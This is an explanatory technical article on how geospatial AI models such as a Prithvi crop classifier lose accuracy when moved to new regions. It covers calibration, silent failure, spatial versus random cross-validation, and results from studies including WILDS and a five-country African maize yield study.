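# Distribution shift across regions: when geospatial AI models fail silently, and how to find out before deployment

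## What silent failure in a new region means

Geospatial AI models use satellite images, weather records and other location data to map or estimate things such as which crop grows in a field, how much it will yield or how far a flood has spread. Developers usually train these models on places with good records, but users often apply them elsewhere. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested a published crop-mapping model, trained on about 5,000 samples of United States farmland, without changing it, at 37 sites in twelve countries. Judged against official crop maps, the model classified 65% of pixels correctly at the average American site and 40% at the average European site.

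Someone who has only the model's European output, and no official map to compare it with, cannot calculate that second figure. The source region is the one that supplied the labelled training data, and the target region is the one where someone wants to use the model. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Accuracy usually falls under distribution shift, but whether the user can notice the fall without labels from the target region is a separate and harder question.

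### How such a model is built, and where its labels come from

The crop model, which is fairly typical, takes three satellite images of the same ground from different dates. Each image records six bands of light (blue, green, red and three in the infrared), so the model receives 18 numbers for every 30-metre pixel. The dates matter because many crops look alike on any single day and differ mainly in when they green up and ripen.

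These numbers go into an encoder, a large neural network called Prithvi-EO-2.0, which NASA and IBM developed. During pretraining, the network learned to fill in hidden parts of satellite images from around the world, without using any crop labels. It is a geospatial foundation model, meaning a network pretrained on unlabelled geographic data and then adapted to many tasks. The encoder turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input inside the model. A much smaller part, the decoder, uses the embedding to assign each pixel one of 13 classes, such as corn, soybeans, winter wheat, forest or open water.

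Only the last step, fine-tuning, uses labels. It trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task or region. So the encoder may have been trained on images from every continent, while all the examples labelled "soybeans" came from American fields.

Crop labels are expensive. The United States Department of Agriculture publishes a national crop map, the Cropland Data Layer, but *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) puts the accuracy of its labels only slightly above 80%. In Europe, farmers report what they grow, largely because the European Union's farm subsidies require it. These labels are precise, but they miss farms that don't declare their crops. *PLANTEUR* (2026), a crop-mapping benchmark for tropical regions that draws on France's register of declared fields, had to drop coffee and vanilla because it had too few samples, since many small farms don't take part in the subsidy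 scheme.

Where no such administration exists, someone has to go out and collect the labels. *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026) had 734 labelled plots for 2018, 669 for 2019 and 1,870 for 2021. More than 90% of the labelled fields were smaller than two hectares, which makes them difficult to label from imagery too. According to *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa* (2024), distinguishing such small fields most accurately requires imagery with a resolution finer than two metres, and no free source offered complete coverage at that resolution every season. The project's labellers used 4.8-metre images instead. Yield records for individual fields are scarce even in rich countries, because governments and companies keep them private.

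As a result, datasets are unevenly spread across regions. In *There Is No Data Like More Data*, Schmitt, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) identified about 300 Earth observation datasets for machine learning. Europe accounted for 21% of them and North America for 18%, compared with 5% for Africa and 4% for South America. A quarter were global, but global datasets can favour the same regions. *SATIN* (2023), a collection of satellite image datasets, notes that many such datasets take their labels from volunteer mapping platforms, which have better coverage where they have more users.

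### Three ways a region can differ

The model's input is x (here the 18 numbers per pixel), and the correct answer is y (the crop). P(x) is how often each input occurs in a region, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given an input. The three standard kinds of shift are changes in these quantities.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a model trained where the soil is red and the roofs are tile may be used where the soil is nearly black and the roofs are tin. A tin roof is still a roof, but its pixel values may be unlike anything in the training data. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well one foundation model's embeddings work for agriculture, lists soil types and planting and harvesting dates among the factors that make satellite and climate inputs differ between regions.

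Label shift is a change in P(y), the proportions of the classes, while each class looks the same as before, as when the target region grows more wheat and less maize but neither crop looks different. An invented example shows how this can cause errors. Suppose a certain pattern of reflected light appears in 30% of wheat fields and 10% of maize fields in both regions. In a source region with 80 maize fields and 20 wheat fields, 8 maize fields and 6 wheat fields show the pattern, so the best prediction is maize, with probability 57%. In a target region with 20 maize fields and 80 wheat fields, 2 maize fields and 24 wheat fields show it. The model still predicts maize with probability 57%, but only 2 of those 26 fields are maize.

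In that example, P(y|x) also changed, even though neither crop changed its appearance. The categories overlap, and which one applies depends on what stays fixed. If the input fully determined the label, so that only wheat ever showed the pattern, P(y|x) would not change. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives this as the case in which label shift and covariate shift can hold at the same time.

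Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of each answer given an input. Crop yield estimation is a clear example. Many estimates use NDVI, a greenness index that compares how much red and near-infrared light a plant canopy reflects. In one of the field trials in *Improving in-season wheat yield prediction using remote sensing and additional agronomic traits*, NDVI was weakly related to yield in modern wheat varieties and not significantly related to it in traditional ones. In another trial, NDVI stopped rising once yields passed eight tonnes per hectare. Two equally green fields can therefore produce quite different harvests, and a model that learned the relation between NDVI and yield in one region will apply it in another where it is wrong.

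The cause is often information missing from the input. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs an example in which a model of employment, trained in West Virginia without data on education, does worse in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. People with the same recorded characteristics have different employment outcomes in the two states because their education differs. For a wheat field, the missing information might be the variety or the fertiliser. Definitions can also differ between regions. Kolluru and colleagues cite a count of more than sixty regional crop maps with largely incompatible lists of classes, so the correct answer for the same field may depend on which map is used for scoring.

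Real regions mix all of this, and it can be hard to say which shift did the damage. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, compared maize yields in five African countries. The averages ran from 1,256 kilograms per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 in Rwanda, and these two countries were also the hardest to predict from the others. Adjei calls this label shift. The yield figures alone don't establish that, since unrecorded differences in soil fertility or seed would produce the same averages by way of concept shift, and Adjei's own list of remedies includes data on exactly those things. (The Nigerian figures also came from district statistics where the others came mostly from individual farms.)

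Satellites photograph a target region every few days, so anyone can observe P(x) there, but observing P(y|x) also requires labels.

### Confidence and calibration

Without labels, a user is likely to look first at the model's confidence. For each pixel, the model gives every class a probability, and these add up to one. Confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Among all the pixels where confidence equals c, a share c should be correct:

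P(correct | confidence = c) = c

Few pixels share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort predictions into B groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|, summed over bins b = 1, …, B

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc_b is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is the mean confidence of all predictions in the bin. Fifteen equal-width bins are a common choice, but two are enough to show how the calculation works.

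Suppose a model classifies 100 pixels from the source region. Sixty fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The other forty fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.60, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is somewhat overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so researchers sometimes also report a signed version, mean confidence minus mean accuracy, which here is 0.78 − 0.71 = 0.07.

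On 100 pixels from a target region, the model might report the same confidences as before but get only 27 of the sixty right (0.45) and 16 of the forty (0.40). The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.35, and accuracy has fallen from 71% to 43%. A user without labels sees no difference, because the confidences are the same and computing ECE requires labels.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) searched 152 papers presenting geospatial foundation models and found none that reported a calibration measure. They also point out that calibration constrains confidence only on average. If 70% of a region is forest, a model that answers "forest" everywhere with confidence 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish forest pixels from others.

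Epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of relevant training data, is meant to capture what plain confidence misses. Researchers often estimate it by measuring how much several predictions for the same input disagree. The predictions can come from an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task, whose answers tend to diverge on inputs for which the training data did not determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation. It runs a single model many times, switching off a random selection of its internal units on each run, and measures how much the answers vary.

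### When a failure counts as silent

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wrote that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" when they meet unexpected inputs, whereas one would hope that well-designed software gives a warning. Some later work applies the term to single predictions. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) define a silent failure as a wrong answer with a high confidence score. Such errors do the most harm where nobody checks the predictions, and Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that deployed image classifiers accept confident predictions automatically.

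For someone deciding whether to use a model in a new region, a silent failure is a large loss of accuracy across that region that no signal available to them without labels reveals. To apply this definition, the user has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter for their purpose, which signals to watch, and what reading of each would count as an alarm. With labels gathered afterwards, the user can then check whether accuracy fell that much without an alarm. Whether a failure is silent depends on the signals watched, so someone who checks only the model's confidence may miss a failure that an ensemble would reveal.

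Silent failure also differs from poor calibration, as Bungert and colleagues stress. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on 5% of the pixels it classifies with 0.95 confidence, which means 50,000 confident errors on a map of a million such pixels. A badly calibrated model's confidence can still serve as a warning if it drops noticeably when accuracy does.

This last situation is the mildest of three that are easy to confuse. At Santa Maria in southern Brazil, Kolluru and colleagues ran the American crop model on images from outside the growing season. Accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.43, while mean confidence fell about half as much, from 0.75 to 0.62. Even so, a user who could compare that confidence with an in-season run would have had reason to worry.

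At Giurgiu in Romania the same change took accuracy from 0.43 to 0.19, while mean confidence went from 0.62 to 0.61. Nobody watching confidence would have noticed anything. (In both places the shift was one of season, with the location held fixed, but the distinction carries over to a change of region.)

Finally, accuracy may fall only for a minority class or in one district, so that the average hides the drop. If a crop covers 5% of a region and the model's accuracy on it drops from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only three percentage points. The Canadian sites in the same study resemble this case. Their overall accuracy averaged 0.46, better than Europe's 0.40, but their macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, was worse, at 0.16 against 0.25. The model did tolerably on a few dominant land-cover classes and missed the minor crops. Even a user who has labels can miss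 this kind of failure if they compute only overall accuracy.

### Why geography is useful evidence

Researchers who study how models cope with unfamiliar data often have to create that data artificially. Lehmann and colleagues, for instance, added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite images, and they acknowledge that such corruptions approximate real shift but do not replace it. Nebraska and Romania already differ in their soils, farm calendars and mix of crops, and a deployed model would encounter these same differences.

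Regions also have borders, so a researcher can withhold one from training and test the model there. Adjei trained on four countries, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each country had been held out. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes EarthShift, a benchmark that pairs datasets from different places, dates and sensors for the same purpose. The correct answer is usually a physical fact, so a surveyor can check the model's prediction by visiting the field, or the user can check it by waiting for the harvest.

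So much differs between two regions that a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show what caused it. Official maps contain errors and use different classes, and Kolluru and colleagues attribute a substantial part of their model's apparent shortfall abroad to mismatched class lists. The most awkward problem is that a researcher can only hold out a region that already has labels. Most tests of transfer therefore take place between well-mapped regions, and a user in a place like the Groundnut Basin has to judge from results obtained elsewhere.

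## Testing a model on regions it was not trained on

A developer who has labels only from the source region can still roughly estimate how a model will do elsewhere by withholding some of those labels from training and testing the model on them. The quality of the estimate depends on which labels they withhold. Most developers choose at random. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the labelled examples into k random groups, or folds (ten is common), trains the model on all but one, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing.

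### Why a random split overstates accuracy

This works well when the examples are independent, but neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Two maize fields a kilometre apart usually get the same rain and have similar soil, their farmers may buy seed from the same dealer, and one satellite image shows them both through the same haze. The model's inputs are therefore similar for the two fields, and so are the correct answers.

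Field surveys usually collect labels in clusters, because travel is expensive. If a developer withholds a random tenth of these labels for testing, most of the test fields still have several close neighbours in the training data. A random test point often has "a near-duplicate in the training set", as *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) puts it. A model can do well on that point by predicting roughly the neighbour's label, even if it has learned nothing about crops that applies elsewhere. A new region has no labelled neighbours, so the random test is easier than the task the model will face there.

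The effect can be very large. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to calculate forest biomass, the weight of the trees per hectare, in one-kilometre squares. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from 9 satellite variables and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil. With ten random folds, the predictions had an R² (here, the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass) of 0.53. The typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19%.

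They repeated the test with 44 geographical clusters as folds, each up to 150 km across. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Always predicting the average of the training data gave an error of 82 tonnes.

Ploton and colleagues also measured how the loss depended on distance by testing the model on single squares after deleting all training data within a given radius. R² fell from 0.50 with nothing deleted to about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. Biomass in these forests is correlated over distances up to about 120 km, which is close to the distance at which the model's apparent skill disappeared.

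Two further checks suggest what the model had learned. A random forest given only latitude and longitude did about as well as the full model at every distance. When the researchers turned the problem round and predicted each square's coordinates from the satellite and environmental variables, the error was only about 25 km. The 36 variables apparently worked as a kind of address, from which the model could look up the biomass of nearby squares. (Ploton and colleagues allow that other satellite variables, such as seasonal changes in reflectance, might do better.)

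Any developer can easily train a coordinates-only model as a check. Ploton and colleagues did this for a published global map of soil nematodes with a reported R² of 0.86, and their model reached an R² of 0.80.

### Holding out places instead of points

There are several ways to put distance between training and test data, and they answer different questions about deployment.

The most common method is to split the data into spatial blocks. The developer lays a grid over the region, or groups the labelled points into clusters, and assigns whole blocks to training or testing. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for models that represent urban areas, divides each city into a 10-by-10 grid and tests on a fifth of the blocks, with five different random assignments. Models often scored higher under random splits than under block splits, and their ranking sometimes changed, so a random split can also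 lead a developer to pick the wrong model. A block test measures how well a model fills gaps about a block wide inside a region that has labels on all sides.

Data can still leak between blocks at their edges, where a test pixel can lie right next to a training pixel, as *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out about two published designs. To prevent this, the developer discards the training data in a strip around each test block, called a buffer. If the model takes in image patches instead of single pixels, the buffer has to be wide enough that no training patch overlaps a test patch.

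Leave-one-region-out testing withholds a whole district, climate zone or country from training, then tests the model there. This measures how well the model performs in a place that contributed no labels, which is what someone about to use it in a new region needs to know. When the withheld region is a country, the result also reflects differences that have little to do with nature, such as seed markets and how officials measure yields. The method's weakness is the small number of regions. A dataset with thousands of fields from five countries gives the developer only five results.

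A fourth approach, nearest neighbour distance matching (NNDM), arranges the test so that test points are about as far from the nearest training point as places on the map are from the nearest label. It is slow because it tests one point at a time and removes nearby training points as needed. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that tests points in groups, or folds, which cut the time for 4,000 clustered points from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

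Their procedure, kNNDM, first measures the distance from each place on the map to its nearest labelled point, and the distance from each labelled point to its nearest labelled neighbour. If a statistical test shows no sign that the labels are clustered relative to the map, random folds will do. Otherwise the program groups the labelled points into clusters by location, merges the clusters into k folds, and does this for many different numbers of clusters. For each candidate it compares two curves: G_map(r), the share of places on the map that have a label within distance r, and G_cv(r), the share of test points that have a training point within r. It keeps the candidate with the smallest area between the curves:

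W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_map(r)| dr

When both sets contain the same number of distances, W is the average absolute difference between matching distances after each set is sorted. Suppose five places on a map lie 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km from the nearest label. If random folds give test distances of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 km, W is 27.6 km. If geographical folds give 15, 20, 35, 40 and 60 km, W is 4 km, so kNNDM would select the geographical folds.

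Linnenbrink and colleagues tested kNNDM in simulations on the Iberian peninsula, where they knew the true values everywhere. It gave fairly reliable error estimates for all five layouts of training points they tried, whereas random folds failed when the points were clustered. The larger W was, the further the estimate tended to be from the true error. W needs only locations, so a user can calculate it before collecting any labels in the target region. It would be very large for a model trained in Nebraska and meant for Romania, because no split of the American fields can put test fields as far from training fields as Romania is from Nebraska.

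### Maize in five African countries

Adjei's maize study shows how much the choice of test matters, because it ran both leave-one-country-out tests across Africa and random five-fold tests on the same 6,404 yield records. Adjei compared three kinds of input: ordinary satellite measurements ("spectral" features, comprising ten bands, four vegetation and water indices, and rainfall statistics), embeddings from Prithvi-EO-1.0, the predecessor of the encoder in the American crop model, and embeddings from ViT-Base, an image model pretrained on everyday photographs. The study tested each input with ridge regression, which is linear, and with random forest and XGBoost, which combine decision trees.

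The score is again R², but with a different formula from the one Ploton and colleagues used:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the measured yield, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the measured yields in the test. Predicting ȳ for every field scores zero, and a model that does worse than that scores below zero. A squared correlation can't be negative, and it ignores bias, so predictions that are all exactly one tonne too high would still score a perfect 1. The R² values of the two studies are therefore not comparable.

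| Input | Method | R², random folds | R², country left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Ridge | 0.191 | −0.093 | 0.284 |
| Spectral | Random forest | 0.289 | −0.073 | 0.362 |
| Spectral | XGBoost | 0.291 | −0.068 | 0.359 |
| Prithvi-EO | Ridge | 0.180 | −0.027 | 0.207 |
| Prithvi-EO | Random forest | 0.294 | −0.068 | 0.362 |
| Prithvi-EO | XGBoost | 0.300 | −0.060 | 0.360 |
| ViT-Base | Ridge | 0.169 | −0.036 | 0.205 |
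| ViT-Base | Random forest | 0.211 | −0.042 | 0.253 |
| ViT-Base | XGBoost | 0.219 | −0.040 | 0.259 |

All nine combinations scored above zero under random folds and below zero on countries left out of training. The gaps in the last column, calculated by subtracting one published score from the other, run from 0.205 to 0.362. Adjei's text gives 0.216 to 0.384, which doesn't match the paper's own result tables, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion. The upper figure looks like an arithmetic error, since 0.191 − (−0.093) is 0.284.

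The yields suggest that the models may have been less able to tell good fields from bad ones in the region they were trained on than the table implies, so their poor results abroad may not show that they lost this ability there.

| Country | Records | Mean yield (kg/ha) | Standard deviation | Distance from overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,396 | 3,278 | 1,592 | +509 |
| Malawi | 1,552 | 1,918 | 1,366 | −851 |
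| Nigeria | 955 | 1,256 | 1,222 | −1,513 |
| Rwanda | 1,138 | 3,993 | 1,874 | +1,224 |
| Tanzania | 1,363 | 3,255 | 1,669 | +486 |
| All | 6,404 | 2,769 | 1,825 | |

The variance between countries is the average of the squared distances in the last column, weighted by each country's number of records. It comes to about 890,000. The variance of all the yields together is 1,825², or about 3,331,000, so differences between the country means account for about 27% of it.

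A model that identified a field's country and predicted that country's average would therefore get an R² of about 0.27 under random folds, without distinguishing between fields in the same country. The best of the nine models scored 0.30. The country-average model's typical error would be about 1,563 kg per hectare, compared with 1,527 for the best model.

It is not known whether the models worked this way. They could have, since rainfall and the look of the landscape differ between these countries, and the central African experiment shows how precisely such variables can identify a location. Scores for each country separately under random folds would help to settle the question, because a model that only recognised the country would score about zero within each one. Adjei calls the random test "within-country", but the folds mix all five countries, so the published scores include any improvement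 that came from telling the countries apart. That improvement disappears when the models are tested on a new country. Its loss may explain much of the gap, and the models may have learned rather little about maize in the first place.

Adjei also tested a baseline that predicts the average yield of the other four countries, and takes its negative R² scores as confirmation that the yield distributions differ. A negative score is weak evidence of this, because any constant other than a country's own average has a negative R² there, however small the difference. The size of the score is more informative. It was −0.14 in Tanzania, whose average is close to the others', and −2.12 in Nigeria. Pooled over the five countries, the baseline's error is about 1,946 kilograms per hectare, compared with 1,850 to 1,908 for the trained models, so something did carry over between countries, but not enough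 to be of much use.

The table's R² scores for left-out countries are calculated from all the predictions pooled together. They range from −0.03 to −0.09, while averaging the five countries' separate scores gives −0.47 to −0.63. The pooled scores are higher because they measure the errors against a total variance that includes the differences between countries. The separate scores also vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.70, and the pooled scores of the nine combinations differ by less than 0.07, so this study does not support a ranking of the three kinds of input.

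This is also not a fair test of what Prithvi can do. The encoder takes in series of images from different dates, but Adjei gave it a single composite for the whole growing season, without fine-tuning, to see whether the pretrained representation alone would transfer. The composite doesn't show how a crop developed over the season, which might be a better indicator of its yield.

The Nigerian data are also a problem, because Adjei attached district statistics to the centre of each district, so the image may not show the farms that produced the maize. Results were still poor when Nigeria was excluded altogether, with an R² of −0.14 to −0.28 on held-out countries using spectral inputs. Excluding Nigeria somewhat weakens the country-mean explanation, because differences between country means account for only about 18% of the variance in the data from the other four countries. Adjei gives no random-fold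 scores without Nigeria to compare with the 18%.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied directly to Ploton and colleagues, disputing that held-out blocks are the better test.

Their argument starts from a definition. A map covers a fixed set of N grid cells, and its accuracy is a fact about those cells. One could compare the prediction with the truth in each of them and average the errors:

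RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)² )

A surveyor can estimate a map's accuracy without visiting every cell by visiting a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Sampling theory guarantees that the estimate is unbiased, whatever the model and wherever its training data came from. Some of the selected cells will lie next to training points, as they should, because some of the map does too. Spatial autocorrelation does not invalidate the estimate, because the random draw makes the test points independent.

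To compare validation methods, Wadoux and colleagues took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 by 1,642 km, and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest, and compared each method's error estimate with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts of training cells. When the cells were spread over the area, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased, but both spatial methods overestimated the error, the one with a buffer by a wide margin.

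This is because the buffer tested the model on a much harder task than making this map. With 500 cells scattered at random over an area of that size, a typical place on the map is only about 28 km from the nearest training cell, but the buffer removed every training cell within 350 km.

Random cross-validation was too optimistic when the training cells were clustered, as Ploton and colleagues would have predicted, so the two sides agree on this point. The advice to use blocks also came with a warning from the start, in Roberts (2017), that blocking may remove whole ranges of conditions from the training data and so overstate interpolation errors. In their buffer test, Ploton and colleagues took some care to avoid this by dropping any test square whose conditions lay outside the range of the remaining training data.

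Wadoux and colleagues complained that nobody had explained what validating a model means, if not validating a map. Rolf (2023) offers an answer in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*. A map's accuracy is an average over a particular area, including the easy places near the labels. Someone who wants to use the model outside the labeled area needs its average performance over the places there. A model can do well on the first measure and still be useless on the second. For example, an R² of 0.53 may accurately describe predictions of central African biomass close to the inventory plots, even if the R² is zero 100 km away.

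The target region contains no training data, so random folds from the source region do not measure how well the model performs there. If the user can collect a probability sample in the target region, Wadoux and colleagues are right that no other test is as good. Before any local labels exist, holding out whole regions of the source data is the closest available approximation to testing in the target region.

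Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, replied that a random sample of the whole globe is hard to imagine for anything that requires digging up soil or counting worms. Most global datasets consist of whatever earlier studies collected, so cross-validation is unavoidable, and its folds should resemble the conditions under which the model will make predictions. They add that if all the labels come from one cluster, no choice of folds can show how the model performs far from it. If the labels come from a few clusters, the data include long distances, but too few independent examples of them to conclude much.

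The newest contributions mostly take this middle position. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, reran the Amazon simulation with two added layouts, one with sparse training data in part of the area and one in which the model had to predict for a separate region. kNNDM gave reliable estimates as long as the training data lay within the area to be mapped. For the separate region, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including spatial blocks. The estimates came closer to the truth when the researchers counted only places with conditions similar to those in the training data. The finding that blocks can be too optimistic is especially important for anyone using them to approve a model for a new country, because the usual complaint is that they are too harsh.

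In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) keep the test points but change how much each one counts. If 10% of the map is far from any label but only 1% of the test points are, those points get about ten times the weight. They weight points by environmental conditions in the same way. In their simulations, this weighting nearly removed the bias, as long as the test points covered the full range of conditions on the map.

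Brenning and Suesse then applied the weighting to nitrogen dioxide in Germany, where half of the 503 monitoring stations stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities. The weighted estimates of error were typically 15–35% lower than the other estimates. Brenning and Suesse attribute this to most of Germany being countryside, although the true error is unknown. After weighting, the 503 stations carried about as much information as 63 equally weighted ones. The method fails where the target region contains conditions that no test point has, because there are no relevant points to give more weight to.

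*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports results from both random and spatial tests and treats them as bounds on the true performance. Reporting both is sensible, but the true performance can fall outside that range. In the Amazon simulation with a separate region, the true error was larger than both estimates, and in Germany it was probably smaller than both.

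### What a tester should write down

A score on held-out regions means little unless the reader knows how large those regions are and how far they are from the training data. Ploton and colleagues could have reported an R² of 0.50, 0.15 or zero for the same model by choosing a buffer of 0, 50 or more than 100 km. The tester should compare the distances used in the test with the distance from the training data to the intended target region, and say so if the target is further away than anything in the test.

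A test report should give the formula for its metric and say whether the tester calculated it on the pooled predictions or averaged it over regions. It should also give the scores of simple baselines: the average of the training data, a model that receives only coordinates, and, if the test covers several countries, the average of each country.

The worst region matters as much as the average. Meyer and Pebesma object that a single figure for a global map hides differences between continents and climate zones, and an average over five countries has the same problem. In Adjei's study, the typical error in Rwanda was above 2,100 kilograms per hectare with every model, while Kenya and Tanzania were the easiest to predict. The mean error is therefore a poor guide for a user whose target region resembles Rwanda.

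Finally, the held-out region must play no part in building the model. If a developer tries twenty settings and keeps the one that does best on Rwanda, the Rwandan score no longer measures accuracy in an unfamiliar country. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer warn about this leakage, which occurs whenever the same folds are used both to choose a model and to report its accuracy. A developer can avoid it by setting Rwanda aside, choosing the settings by leaving out each of the other four countries in turn, and then testing on Rwanda once. The inner tests should leave out whole countries too, because random folds would favour whichever settings are best at copying from neighbours. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, compare such a model to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's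 unintended signals.

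## How much accuracy models lose between regions, and when they keep it

Models can lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their skill between regions, and often neither extreme is visible in a benchmark's average. Two satellite datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, are early examples of this.

In the first, FMoW-WILDS, a model looks at a colour satellite image and chooses one of 62 uses for the building or land in it, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. The 76,863 training images date from before 2013 and the main test images from 2016 to 2018. Both periods include all five world regions, though Africa and Oceania supply the fewest images. A standard neural network correctly classified 59.7% of images of new locations from the training years and 53.0% of images from the later years. Accuracy fell further in Africa than this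 average suggests.

| Region | Accuracy, training years (%) | Accuracy, 2016–2018 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |

The benchmark's headline measure, accuracy in the worst region, fell from 58.3% to 32.3%. The lower figure is for Africa, but the higher one is for a different region, because Africa was one of the two easiest regions in the training years. Accuracy in Africa fell by 37 points. A developer who checked each region separately, but only on images from the training years, would have had no reason to worry about Africa.

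The African images contain fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than images from other regions. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the model did well on the older African images. *WILDS* also suggests that Africa may have changed more than other regions over the period.

The second dataset, PovertyMap-WILDS, covers 19,669 places in 23 African countries. A model estimates each place's wealth, measured by what households there own, from a satellite image and the brightness of the place's lights at night. In each of five rounds, the model was trained on 13 or 14 countries and tested on four or five others. The correlation between estimated and surveyed wealth was 0.82 for new places in the training countries and 0.78 for places in the test countries, so the model seems to have kept nearly all of its accuracy.

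But much of that skill consists of telling towns from countryside, which is easier and matters less to an aid agency choosing between poor villages. Among rural places alone, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.46. (As correlations, these figures would not reveal it if the model overestimated wealth throughout a country.)

### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the region

Some regions are harder for any model, wherever its training data came from. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to pick out in a photograph where they grow close together. To separate this from the effect of the shift, *WILDS* compares the source-trained model with one trained on the same amount of data, part of it from the target. Let S be the source-trained model's score in the source, T its score in the target, and M the target score of the model with mixed training data. Then

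S − T = (S − M) + (M − T)

The first bracket roughly measures how much harder the target is, and the second measures the loss from training without target data. For the worst region in FMoW-WILDS, M was 48.6%, so about 10 of the 26 points lost come from difficulty and 16 from the shift. For rural places in PovertyMap-WILDS, M was 0.60, slightly above S, so the shift accounts for the entire loss.

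Calculating M requires many target labels, and most studies report only S − T. The losses they report therefore include any extra difficulty of the target region itself. The *WILDS* losses are also probably larger than usual, because *WILDS* selected datasets with large drops and left out others where a real shift did little harm.

### Accuracy on the line

A developer choosing between models may want to know whether the best one in the source region will also be the best in the target. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several image datasets and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy under shift. On FMoW-WILDS, the 162 models lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.984. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, modern neural networks, and networks pretrained on everyday photographs all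 lay on the same line.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. A one-point gain means more at 98% accuracy, where it removes half the errors, than at 60%. The researchers therefore applied the function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy in the source has an expected accuracy of 69% in the target, a loss of 15 points. A model with 97.7% accuracy in the source has an expected accuracy of 93.3% in the target, a loss of about 4 points. The more accurate model loses less, even though it is not especially robust to the shift.

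Effective robustness measures how far a model lies above or below the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined it as

ρ(f) = acc_target(f) − β(acc_source(f))

where β is the target accuracy that the line predicts from a model's source accuracy. In the invented example, a model with 84% in the source and 74% in the target has an effective robustness of +5 points. The measure can mislead someone who only wants the best map. A model with 70% in the source and 65% in the target has an effective robustness of +14 points, because the line predicts 51% for it, but it is still less accurate in the target than an ordinary model with 84% and 69%.

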